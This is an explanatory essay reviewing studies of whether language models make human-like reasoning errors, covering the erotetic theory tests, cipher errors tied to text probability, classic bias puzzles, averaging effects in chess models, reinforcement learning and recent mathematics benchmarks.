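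In the formal version, the reasoner counts how many basic statements each alternative shares with the new information and keeps the alternatives that share the most. Koralus has proved that a reasoner who raises enough further questions will reach only conclusions that meet the usual standards of logic. People often stop before that point because asking more questions takes effort.

The first two steps work well on many other problems. Suppose that if a hand contains an ace, it also contains a king, and that it contains an ace. The first premise gives two alternatives, a hand with an ace and a king or a hand with no ace. The second premise matches the first alternative, so the reasoner correctly concludes that there is a king, and no further question would overturn this conclusion.

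A learner that had seen only arguments like this one could not tell whether to keep the best match or to rule out only what the premises contradict, because both rules give the same answer. It would be like somebody who has seen 2, 4, 8 and has to decide whether the next number is 14 or 16. The two rules give different answers to problems like the one about Mary's ace, but people seldom write out such problems with the right answer. A model could therefore plausibly learn the faulty rule from correct examples, but this doesn't show that models do. Their architecture might favour some third rule, or a modest number of logic textbooks might be enough to teach the correct one.

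One may also doubt whether the 60% are reasoning badly. If we know only that one of the two situations is real, learning that Sally has a king makes the situation that includes a king more likely. "Mary probably has an ace" could therefore be a sensible guess, but it is a mistake to conclude that she must have one.

### Three generations of GPT

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested their claim in March 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took 61 problems from Koralus's book on the theory, including Wason's card puzzle and several other classics of psychology. In one of these classics, people read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They tend to think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The combination can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. According to the theory,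 people make this error because the description of Linda matches the first option better.

They put each problem to the models in two ways. In one version they asked what, if anything, followed from the premises, and in the other they asked whether the answer that the theory predicts followed. For problems about probabilities and choices, they adapted the wording. The results were:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
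|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a correct answer | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Produced a human-like fallacy | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Endorsed a human-like fallacy when asked about it | 18% | 23% | 20% |

The main result, in the second row, is that GPT-4 gave more correct answers than GPT-3 but also produced nearly twice as many human-like fallacies. With 61 problems, the percentages mean that the fallacies the theory predicts made up 11 of GPT-3's 27 wrong answers, 20 of GPT-3.5's 32, and 21 of GPT-4's 22.

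Some of the models' explanations also resembled the theory. The first premise of one problem was that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. The second was that Jane is kneeling by the fire. GPT-4 replied that "it follows that the first part of the statement is true", and concluded that Jane is looking at the TV.

The evidence is thin, though. The rise from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 amounts to nine problems, and there was no significant rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The models endorsed fallacies at about the same rate in all three generations, so the increase appears only when they had to produce a conclusion themselves. Many of the problems are famous, and although Koralus and Wang-Maścianica reworded some of them, the models had probably read about the others. OpenAI also changed the size and training of its models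 between versions without publishing the details, so we can't tell which change mattered.

A second experiment tested the theory's remedy. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica retested each model on the problems where it had committed a fallacy of the kind that the theory's basic step explains, this time telling it to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives. This prevented 14 of GPT-3.5's 17 fallacies, whereas a plain instruction to reason step by step prevented only 4. But it did no better than the plain instruction on GPT-3 (4 of 8 with either) or GPT-4 (7 of 19, against 8). If the models' errors came from skipping the third step, we would expect the remedy to do clearly better than the plain instruction on more than one of the three models.

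### A test with 383 new problems

Richardson and colleagues, a group that includes both authors of the 2023 study, built a larger test from problems that were unlikely to be in any model's training text. Their paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Their program starts with simple argument patterns from Koralus's book, alters them at random (for example, by negating a statement or adding an alternative), and combines them into a list of premises. It keeps a problem only if:

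- the premises contain between 4 and 11 basic statements in total;
- the theory predicts that people will draw a single definite conclusion;
- that conclusion does not follow logically.

The program produced 400 problems, and the researchers removed 17 that did not meet these conditions. They put the remaining 383 into words, using 12 themes such as alchemy, magical creatures and newly discovered planets. Nobody has beliefs about whether cosmic dust is "time-bending", so content effects should have little influence.

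In one problem, the first premise is that moon 2 either is or is not visible to the naked eye, and the second is that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible to the naked eye. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible. This does not follow, because the first premise is true whatever the facts are, and the second would be true if only asteroid B were visible. The theory predicts this error because the second premise repeats a possibility from the first, that moon 2 is visible.

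Richardson and colleagues asked 38 models what, if anything, followed from each set of premises, and told them that perhaps nothing did. GPT-4.1-mini, which could not see the premises, translated the answers into logical notation. One program then checked whether each answer followed from the premises, and another checked whether the theory predicted it. An answer that the theory predicts but that does not follow counts as a human-like fallacy. They computed for each model:

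fallacy rate = human-like fallacies / all logically incorrect answers

Despite its name, this is a measure of error composition.

They measured capability by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Models with higher scores tended to have higher fallacy rates. The rank correlation was 0.360, on a scale where 0 means no relation between the two orderings and 1 means identical orderings. If there were no real relation, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 2.7% of the time. In a straight-line fit, the Arena score accounts for only about 13% of the variation in fallacy rates, which means that many models depart from the trend.

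A score based on people's votes might favour models that think like people, which would weaken the result. Richardson and colleagues therefore checked two other measures. For the 19 models with estimates of training computation, the rank correlation between computation and the fallacy rate was 0.489. For the nine with scores on HELM, a collection of standard tests from Stanford University, an exponential curve fitted the scores with a correlation of 0.796. Both correlations were statistically significant. These results make it less likely that the trend is peculiar to the Arena, but they are not independent replications because they reuse the same answers from some of the same models.

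According to the theory, the order of the premises also matters. An answer has to come after its question, so people who hear about Sally's king first should be less likely to treat it as answering the question. Experiments on people have found such an effect with a similar problem. Reversing the premises also turned many of the models' fallacies into correct answers. The share ranged from 20% for one of Meta's small Llama models to 88% for a version of GPT-3.5, and the change was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models.

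This is evidence against the idea that the models were applying logical rules and making occasional mistakes, since order is irrelevant to logic. It is weaker evidence that they reason as the theory says people do. In the example Richardson and colleagues print, the theme changes from psychic powers to engineered organisms along with the order. They don't report a comparison in which only the theme changed, so some of the fallacies might have disappeared even without the change in order. Song and colleagues also point out in their survey that a model's architecture alone can produce order effects.

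### What the correlation supports

Richardson and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's Arena score and human-like fallacies as a share of all its answers, so their result does not show that better models make more human mistakes. The proportion of correct answers, which averaged 40.6% and ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%, also had no significant relation to the score. If stronger models make about as many errors as weaker ones and a larger share of those errors is human-like, the number of human-like errors should rise too. Perhaps it did rise slightly, but too unevenly across the 38 models to detect.

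The scoring may partly explain the surprising lack of improvement in correct answers. An answer counts as correct if it follows from the premises, however little it says. One of Google's Gemma models got credit for replying that it could not conclude anything. A model that gave this reply every time would get full marks without doing any logic, while a stronger model that looked for an interesting conclusion would risk getting it wrong.

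The program kept only problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. The average of 40.6% on these 383 problems therefore doesn't show how often the same models err on ordinary problems, where the quick procedure usually gives the right answer.

The errors may also not be the ones people would make. The study shows that they match a theory of human reasoning, but no people took this test. The theory has experimental support on simpler problems, such as those about cards, but one of the generated problems has five premises about the properties of "voidite" and "darkonium". People might well give up on it or make a mistake that the theory doesn't predict.

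The trend may have a more mundane explanation. Weak models can make many kinds of errors, including misreading the premises or contradicting themselves. Stronger models make fewer such errors, so more of their remaining errors are clear, definite statements that almost follow from the premises, like those the theory predicts. The match with the theory could therefore improve with capability even if no model filtered alternatives as people supposedly do.

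One of the printed examples shows how a model can give the answer the erotetic theory predicts without reasoning as the theory describes. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave an answer that counted as a human-like fallacy. In its explanation, it first accepted that voidite both is and is not self-repairing, then dealt with the contradiction by ignoring a premise. That is nothing like the process in the theory, though a model's explanation may not describe how it really reached its answer.

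Richardson and colleagues claim only a correlation, and they suggest other explanations for it. Stronger models may have trained on more examples of bad human reasoning, or training on human ratings may have made models more alike. The 38 models are also not independent, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral made 22 of them, and models from one company often share data and methods. The usual significance test ignores this, so the evidence for a trend is somewhat weaker than one would conclude from the 2.7%.

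Finally, the test gave the models little opportunity to reason. The printed prompts ask for an immediate answer, and the reasoning models had at most 2,400 tokens for their working. According to the theory, people avoid these fallacies by taking the time to ask further questions, so a test that discourages this should produce more fallacies. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the few reasoning models in the sample, seems to have committed hardly any. Reversing the premises removed half of its fallacies, and the reported test statistic matches a drop from two to one. A result from one model is weak evidence, but it fits the large drop in content effects that Bertolazzi and colleagues found when models reasoned step by step.

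### Newer models

The newest models in the sample, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. Developers have since put much more training into long reasoning, so the trend may not have continued. The test would be easy to repeat, because the original experiment cost less than $1,000 in computing and the problem generator is free for anyone to use, according to *Humans In Humans Out*, a page from HAILab, the Oxford laboratory behind both studies. But nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models. *NeuReasoner* (2026) cites the study, but it uses the erotetic theory to help design a reasoning system rather than to repeat the test.

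The closest recent evidence comes from *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026), which tested four reasoning models and three other models on 200 short arguments. Most were of kinds where formal logic and everyday judgement disagree. One argument starts from the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is parked outside. Standard logic counts this as valid because it treats any "if" statement with a false first part as true. The reasoning models nearly always accepted it, though almost nobody would in conversation.

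People also accept some inferences that formal logic rejects. Someone who is told that they may have cake or fruit will naturally conclude that they may have cake, although this does not follow in the standard logic of permission. The reasoning models matched everyday judgement much less often on arguments where it conflicts with logic than on other arguments. Ordinary models that wrote out their working were often closer to everyday judgement, even when they shared a base model with the reasoning model. Telling the models to answer as people naturally would helped only partly. With that instruction, OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, followed formal logic about as often as everyday judgement.

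This suggests that training for reasoning can move a model away from human habits of inference, the opposite of what one would expect from the trend that Richardson and colleagues found. But the two studies are hard to compare because Ozeki and colleagues did not include problems like the one about Mary's ace, and they took their everyday judgements from the literature in logic and linguistics without testing people on the arguments. Their results also show that reasoning less like a human is not always an improvement, since a model that does not conclude that you may have cake avoids a formal fallacy but misunderstands the offer.

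Other recent work finds human-like errors outside deductive logic. People tend to see meaningful connections between unrelated things, which contributes to stereotypes and conspiracy theories. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with human participants and reports the same tendency in models. It also traces the unsupported inferences to patterns in the models' internal activity and shows that altering these patterns can reduce conspiracy-like reasoning in open models. However, *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) finds that people and models give different answers when they judge what probably follows from everyday, uncertain events. Learning from human text evidently doesn't guarantee human judgements, even about everyday events that people often write about.

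## The view that models make errors of their own kind

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (January 2025), Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue that language models' mistakes differ from ours in how weird they are, rather than how frequent or serious. They give the examples of a chatbot telling someone to eat rocks or put glue on a pizza. It is hard to name the human bias behind such advice.

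People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They make more mistakes when tired or distracted, and they often show that they are out of their depth, for example by saying "I don't know". According to Schneier and Sanders, a model's mistakes are spread much more evenly across subjects, so it might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. They add that the model sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

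They think this matters because our methods for catching mistakes rely on the human pattern. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless when they do one task for too long, and surgical teams count their instruments. Spot checks also rely on this pattern. Suppose a worker answers 50 questions in each of 20 subjects and gets 50 of the 1,000 wrong. If all the errors are in one subject, checking one answer per subject will reveal it, and somebody else can redo that subject. If the errors are scattered at random, the same 20 checks have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none, and finding one doesn't help locate the other 49.

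Schneier and Sanders suggest that developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes by penalizing unintelligible ones more heavily. They also suggest that users could ask a model the same question many times in different words, which a person would not tolerate, and combine the answers.

### Different limits, different biases

The essay relies on examples and doesn't explain why models should err differently. One possible explanation comes from Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*. He argues that human intelligence has been shaped by three limits:

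- **Time.** People have to learn everything they know in less than a million hours of experience.
- **Computation.** Each person has one brain, with a fixed capacity.
- **Communication.** People cannot copy the contents of one brain into another.

AI systems can escape all three. GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens, and Griffiths estimates that a person would have to talk nonstop for over 5,000 years to produce as many words. Developers can also add computing power or copy what one system has learned into another.

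Griffiths illustrates the difference with the Rubik's cube. Computers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, which is never more than 20 moves, but the solutions have little structure and fill a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They use a method that fits in a short booklet and work towards subgoals, such as completing one side. The two approaches would also fail differently. Somebody who misremembers a step in the booklet will get stuck at the same stage every time, while a corrupted entry in the table could ruin the solution from one position without affecting those from neighbouring positions.

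Griffiths mainly explains human strengths, such as learning from a few examples, but the argument also applies to biases. If people drop possibilities too early because keeping track of them takes effort, as the erotetic theory holds, a system with computation to spare has less need to do so. It may instead have biases that come from its own limits.

A language model writes one token at a time and cannot go back to change what it has written. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 that a pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together and that the pen costs $2 less than the pencil, and asked it to give the price of the pen before its reasoning. GPT-4 answered $1.25, but the right answer is 25 cents. It then worked out correctly that the pencil costs $2.25, and finished by writing that 2.25 − 2 = 1.25. A person in a hurry would be more likely to say 50 cents, and few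 people would get that subtraction wrong.

The argument from limits applies only to systems that work out their own methods, but language models learn from text written by people who had human limits. A computer with room for the whole lookup table could still learn the booklet method if its training rewarded copying human solvers. A model could therefore acquire human biases that its own limits would not produce, and have biases of its own as well.

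### How likely text attracts wrong answers

Griffiths also co-wrote *Embers of Autoregression*, which applies the same approach to language models. Autoregression means predicting each word from the ones before it. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system built to predict internet text should do better when a task is common in that text and when the right answer is likely text. They expected this even for tasks where a simple rule determines the answer, making probability irrelevant.

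Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". There are 25 possible shifts, and the same method decodes them all, but people write about three of them far more than the rest. Online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2.

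The same thing happened with other tasks:

| Task | GPT-4 on the first version | GPT-4 on the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of several words / the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 / multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically / in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Sort numbers upwards / downwards | 82% | 80% |

The formula with 9/5 is common online because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the one with 7/5 has no particular use. The last row makes it unlikely that GPT-4 simply has trouble doing things backwards. Alphabetical order turns up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order in a large sample of web text, but people mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 did about equally well on those two.

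The probability of the answer mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from a news site but only 13% of sentences that the researchers had turned into nonsense by replacing and shuffling words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, a basic result about probabilities:

P(answer given the coded text) ∝ P(coded text given the answer) × P(answer)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the code, and the second measures how likely the answer is as English. For someone who has mastered the cipher, the first factor is zero for every answer except the right one, so the second makes no difference. A model that has only partly learned the cipher gives some weight to near misses, so the second factor can determine which answer it gives.

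One of the coded sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model assigns the coded last word a probability of 0.9 if the original was "owl" and 0.01 if it was "own", but assigns "own" a probability of 0.5 at the end of that sentence and "owl" only 0.0001. The products are 0.00009 for "owl" and 0.005 for "own", so the model favours the wrong word by about 55 to 1. GPT-4 also changed "collaborate with otters" to "collaborate with others", and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". With a shift of 10, which it had hardly learned, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

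McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models calculate these two factors separately, only that their behaviour should look as if they did.

These results support Schneier and Sanders's claim that models' errors come with no sign of ignorance, but undermine their claim that the errors are random. When McCoy and colleagues collected fifteen wrong answers from GPT-4 and asked it to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 10, it answered 1 every time. But the errors clustered where text is rare, which is a kind of edge of knowledge, though not one that a human checker would think to look for. In one of the printed examples, GPT-4 was given 29 letters to count and answered 30, which is a much more common number in text. Hardly anyone would expect that mistake from a system that can count 30 letters.

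### The same tests on reasoning models

GPT-4 answered most of these questions without writing out any working. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1-preview did far better than GPT-4, but it was still less accurate when the correct answer was improbable. Its accuracy on the ciphers was 92% for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable.

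The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, perhaps because the tasks had become too easy to reveal it. When the researchers made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens to join the second letters of words than to join the first letters, although it was nearly always right in both cases.

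McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why reasoning did not remove the effect. The model generates its reasoning the same way as any other text, so likely words can displace correct ones there too. And if it compares several lines of reasoning, it may tend to choose one that leads to a plausible-sounding answer. They mention running code as a possible fix, since a short program decodes "owl" as easily as "own".

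Later studies of ciphers are consistent with this. On the tests in *CipherBank* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.7 out of 100, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, scored 17.8. But R1's scores ranged from under 1% on one cipher to 88% on another. Models generally did better on structured text, such as quotations from Shakespeare, than on less predictable text.

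*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o was asked to decode the nonsense text "udnler coptzh", written in a Caesar cipher with a shift of 3. The right answer is "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o answered "ranker zlmqwe", decoding the second word correctly but turning the first into an English word. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a new way of writing instructions for models raised accuracy more on uncommon shifts than on common ones, which suggests that the uncommon shifts were still limiting the models' performance.

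The models in these studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the best models of 2026 decode ciphers. If a model made no mistakes on such tasks, its accuracy would show no effect, and researchers would have to look for the effect in harder tasks, as they did with o1.

### Seven models on the classic bias tests

Ciphers are an unusual use of a language model, and McCoy and colleagues chose their tasks to make models fail. Problems that psychologists designed to make people fail are a fairer test for human-like errors. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) tested seven models on twelve such problems, including Wason's cards and the Linda problem. Three of the twelve were reworded versions that people find easier. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2 and three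 sizes of Meta's Llama 2.

Each model answered each problem ten times, for a total of 120 answers per model. The researchers checked both the final answer and the reasoning, and they counted a wrong answer as human-like if it matched the bias that the problem was designed to reveal. GPT-4 did best:

| GPT-4's answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct, with sound reasoning | 69.2% |
| Correct, with faulty reasoning | 11.7% |
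| Wrong, showing the human bias | 4.2% |
| Wrong, despite sound reasoning | 0.8% |
| Wrong in some other way | 14.2% |

These percentages correspond to 23 wrong answers, 5 of which showed the human bias. Most of the other models' errors were not human-like either. Claude 2 had the largest share of human-like errors, at 15 out of 41. The rest were largely faulty logic, false statements and bad arithmetic.

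In one version of Wason's puzzle, the solver has to choose which letters to turn over to check that they have enough postage. Bard correctly explained why both the third and fourth letters had to be turned over, but then answered that only the fourth did. The easier wording didn't generally help the models as it helps people, except on a problem about medical testing.

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica found that 21 of GPT-4's 22 wrong answers were human-like fallacies, compared with 5 of 23 in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study. The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica took theirs from a book about a theory that predicts particular fallacies. Several of Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's problems require calculation, which all seven models handled worse. Calculations can go wrong in many ways that psychologists have not named. The share of a model's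 errors that are human-like is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test.

The 120 answers are also less evidence than they seem, because one difficult problem can produce ten wrong answers. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treat the models' inconsistency between attempts as a further kind of irrationality that sets them apart from people. This comparison is hard to make fairly, because psychologists normally ask each person once, and a person given the same puzzle ten times would remember earlier attempts.

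### Whether people do the same

People also find familiar material easier, so the effect of probability may not be unique to models. McCoy and colleagues accept much of this, citing experiments in which people did better on a task they had practised than on a similar new one, and others in which bilingual people did arithmetic better in the language they had learned it in. People also correct unlikely sentences without noticing. When told that "the mother gave the candle the daughter", they often take it to mean she gave the candle to the daughter. McCoy and colleagues think people might well read "owl" as "own" too.

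They expect the difference to be one of degree. A person who can decode a shift of 3 understands the method and can apply it to a shift of 2, perhaps a little more slowly. This is plausible, but they tested no people, and they say that a firm conclusion would require giving people and models the same items.

Schneier and Sanders similarly concede that the wording of a question changes people's answers in opinion polls as well as models' answers to prompts. They also concede that some tricks that get models to break their rules, such as pretending to be somebody else, work on people. Other tricks, such as spelling out a forbidden request in pictures made of keyboard characters, would not fool any person.

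*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* also gives some evidence that newer models and people find some of the same questions difficult. Reasoning models tended to write more before answering the questions on which people's judgements varied most, with a correlation of 0.44 for the models taken together. The amount they wrote was more weakly correlated, at 0.23, with how long people took to answer.

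A preference for likely text could produce both strange errors and human ones. It turns "owl" into "own", and it could also lead a model to accept an invalid argument because the conclusion sounds right, as people do. The error looks human when the likely answer is also the one that tempts people. Finding strange errors in models therefore doesn't show that they are free of human ones.

### Whether odd errors belong to weak models

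Another reply is that we should expect strange mistakes from a system that cannot yet do the task. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's summary, Hagendorff and colleagues gave a series of OpenAI models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. As the models grew, most of their answers went from odd, to wrong in the way people are wrong, to correct.

A separate team describes much the same sequence in *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, a post about its own experiments. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The oldest models gave no sensible answers to such problems, later ones tended to make the human error (here, answering 10 cents instead of 5), and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. Even so, the problems people found hardest were not always the hardest for the models.

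*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) gives a more recent example of an odd failure that better models avoid. The task was to find the one biased button by trying the buttons over several rounds. Weaker models often stayed close to the 25% accuracy expected from guessing, however many rounds they had. All eight setups with extended reasoning improved with more evidence, by 40 percentage points on average.

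This reply is right about many of the odd errors, but not all. GPT-4 was the strongest model that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested, and most of its mistakes were still not the ones humans make. o1, a much stronger model, still decoded likely sentences better than unlikely ones. Better models make fewer strange errors on any given test, but the errors may persist in rarer and harder material, where users are less likely to notice them.

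Some researchers think models would differ from people even if their answers were identical. *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, by the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi (*Scientific American*, May 2026), describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources. The models often reached similar verdicts, but people justified theirs by citing facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns of language. Quattrociocchi concludes that models match human judgements for reasons that "bear no resemblance to human reasoning", and that a model cannot represent truth at all.

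The experiment doesn't establish that much. Models' explanations may not describe how they reached their answers, and the same may be true of people's explanations. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a direction inside their models that separates "true" from "false", which fits badly with the claim about truth. That direction might track only what people usually write, but the models were at least using something closer to truth than the frequency of particular words.

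## The view that training can remove human errors

A model that learns errors from human text does not have to keep them. If writers make different mistakes, the most common answer among them can be better than a typical writer's, and a model trained on all their writing might give that answer. Developers can also reward a model for correct answers instead of for writing what people would write. If either approach worked well enough, the mistakes in the training text would matter little.

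### Averaging many writers

Suppose that 11 people write down an answer to the same yes-or-no question. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that at least six of them are right is:

P(majority right) = sum over k from 6 to 11 of C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k)

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 11. The sum is about 75%, so the majority is considerably more reliable than any one writer. A majority of 101 writers would be right about 98% of the time.

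The same arithmetic makes a majority less reliable than a single writer when each writer is more likely to be wrong than right. If a question contains a trap that draws most people to the same wrong answer, and each writer has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 11 is right only about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2% of the time. On Wason's abstract puzzle, which fewer than one in ten of his subjects solved, a majority of 11 would be right less than once in 3,000 tries.

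Pretraining teaches a model roughly how often writers give each answer to a question. The model's temperature setting then controls how often it picks something other than the likeliest continuation. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned that 60% of writers answer correctly will be right 60% of the time. To apply a lower temperature, the usual method is to raise each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescale the results to add up to 1. With a temperature of 0.1, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.98 and 0.02, so the model nearly always gives the majority's answer.

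Low temperature also makes common errors more frequent. A model that had learned to give "D and 3" a probability of 0.7 in Wason's puzzle would give that wrong answer almost every time at a temperature of 0.1. Taking the majority answer from several models has the same weakness if the models share errors.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the averaging argument on chess. They trained three small language models to predict the text of human game records from the website Lichess, one character at a time. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The training did not include the rules, a view of the board or rewards for winning. The researchers then measured each model's rating in 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its levels.

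At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500, well above the rating of any player in their training data. They lost this advantage at a temperature of 1. The theory predicts this because a model that reproduces the mixture of moves in its training data can't do better than the best player who supplied them, at least if each player is equally likely to have supplied any given move.

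Most of the gain seems to have come from avoiding blunders. In the weakest model's games, low temperature raised the chance of winning, estimated using Stockfish, by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for a long time and then give away the queen. If different players blunder in different positions, a blunder is rarely the most common move in a given position.

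The third model did not surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that players rated 1500 differ less from each other than weaker players do, so averaging can remove less error. Their measurements of the variety of moves fit this explanation but cover only positions that occur often, and most positions in the middle of a game occur once. With only three models, other explanations remain possible. Zhang and colleagues also say that their results concern removing errors and are not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond those of a human expert.

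A later paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), replaced the chess players with simulated writers who described a fictional world. With 100 writers who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their texts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 of the writers would give the right answer to a question, while the other 80 would scatter over many wrong answers, so the right answer could be the most common one without a majority.

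Abreu and colleagues concede that people often share misconceptions, but they describe how a model could still learn the truth if those who know a subject write more about it. Suppose three astronomers and seven other people write about why summer is warmer than winter, and the seven wrongly believe that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer. The seven would outvote the astronomers, but if each astronomer writes ten pages and everyone else writes one, the model is trained on 30 correct pages and 7 wrong ones. In the simulations, models became highly accurate when there were enough writers and each wrote mostly about what they knew, even though each writer knew only a small part of the whole.

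This helps with the seasons, which experts explain correctly, but it helps less when the people who write most about a subject are the most mistaken, as with a conspiracy theory that everyone else ignores.

### Rewarding the right answer

AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any person, learned by playing against itself and being rewarded for winning, rather than by averaging people's moves. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers applies a similar idea to language models, with an answer key or a checking program in place of the game's result.

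*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such training run, which used 48,000 mathematics problems. At each of 200 steps, the model attempted 512 problems 16 times each, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. The method compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The method then adjusts the model to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

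Unlike averaging, this training can replace a common wrong answer with a rarer correct one. Suppose that 12 of the 16 attempts at Wason's puzzle give "D and 3" and the other 4 give "D and 7". Lowering the temperature would make "D and 3" more common, but the training rewards "D and 7", which could become the model's usual answer after enough repetitions. If all 16 attempts give "D and 3", however, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. The training can therefore correct a human error only if the model already avoids it occasionally or learns a better method from other problems.

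Researchers disagree about whether the training teaches models new methods or makes them choose better among the methods they have. Cheng and colleagues compared a Qwen model before and after training on 240 questions. The average number of different approaches it took to a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that the original had not used in 16 attempts at the same question, though the original might have used it with more attempts.

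The trained models usually did better in mathematics on the first attempt. But when Cheng and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original models often solved more problems. One exception was BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved. Training raised the model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

On this evidence, the training mostly makes a model rely on whichever of its methods lead to right answers. Many of these methods presumably came from human text, so the model may still reason in human ways but choose good ones more often. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) adds that systems such as DeepSeek-R1 acquired habits like correcting their own work, which are hard to teach by having a model copy examples.

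### Mathematics at the end of 2026

Mathematics suits this method because its answers are right or wrong, and a computer can often check them. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI's researchers celebrated about five years ago when a model scored 55% on a set of school problems. Children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the same set.

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a much harder test, and Tier 4 contains its hardest problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro set a Tier 4 record by solving 15 of 48 problems (31%), up from 19%. Epoch later corrected the problem set, and on the new version GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest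 problems*. By 12 September 2026, AI systems had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026) from the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位).

These scores show that models now make far fewer errors on such problems, but not what kind of errors remain. Tier 4 has only a few dozen problems, so a score of 88% leaves about five wrong answers. These could be arithmetic slips, human-like fallacies or something odder, but five are too few to establish a pattern. A right answer can also come with poor reasoning. Several mathematicians reviewed GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions and mostly approved of them, but some thought the explanations lacked precision.

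Nor can we tell how much of the improvement is due to reinforcement learning, because companies have changed other things about their models too.

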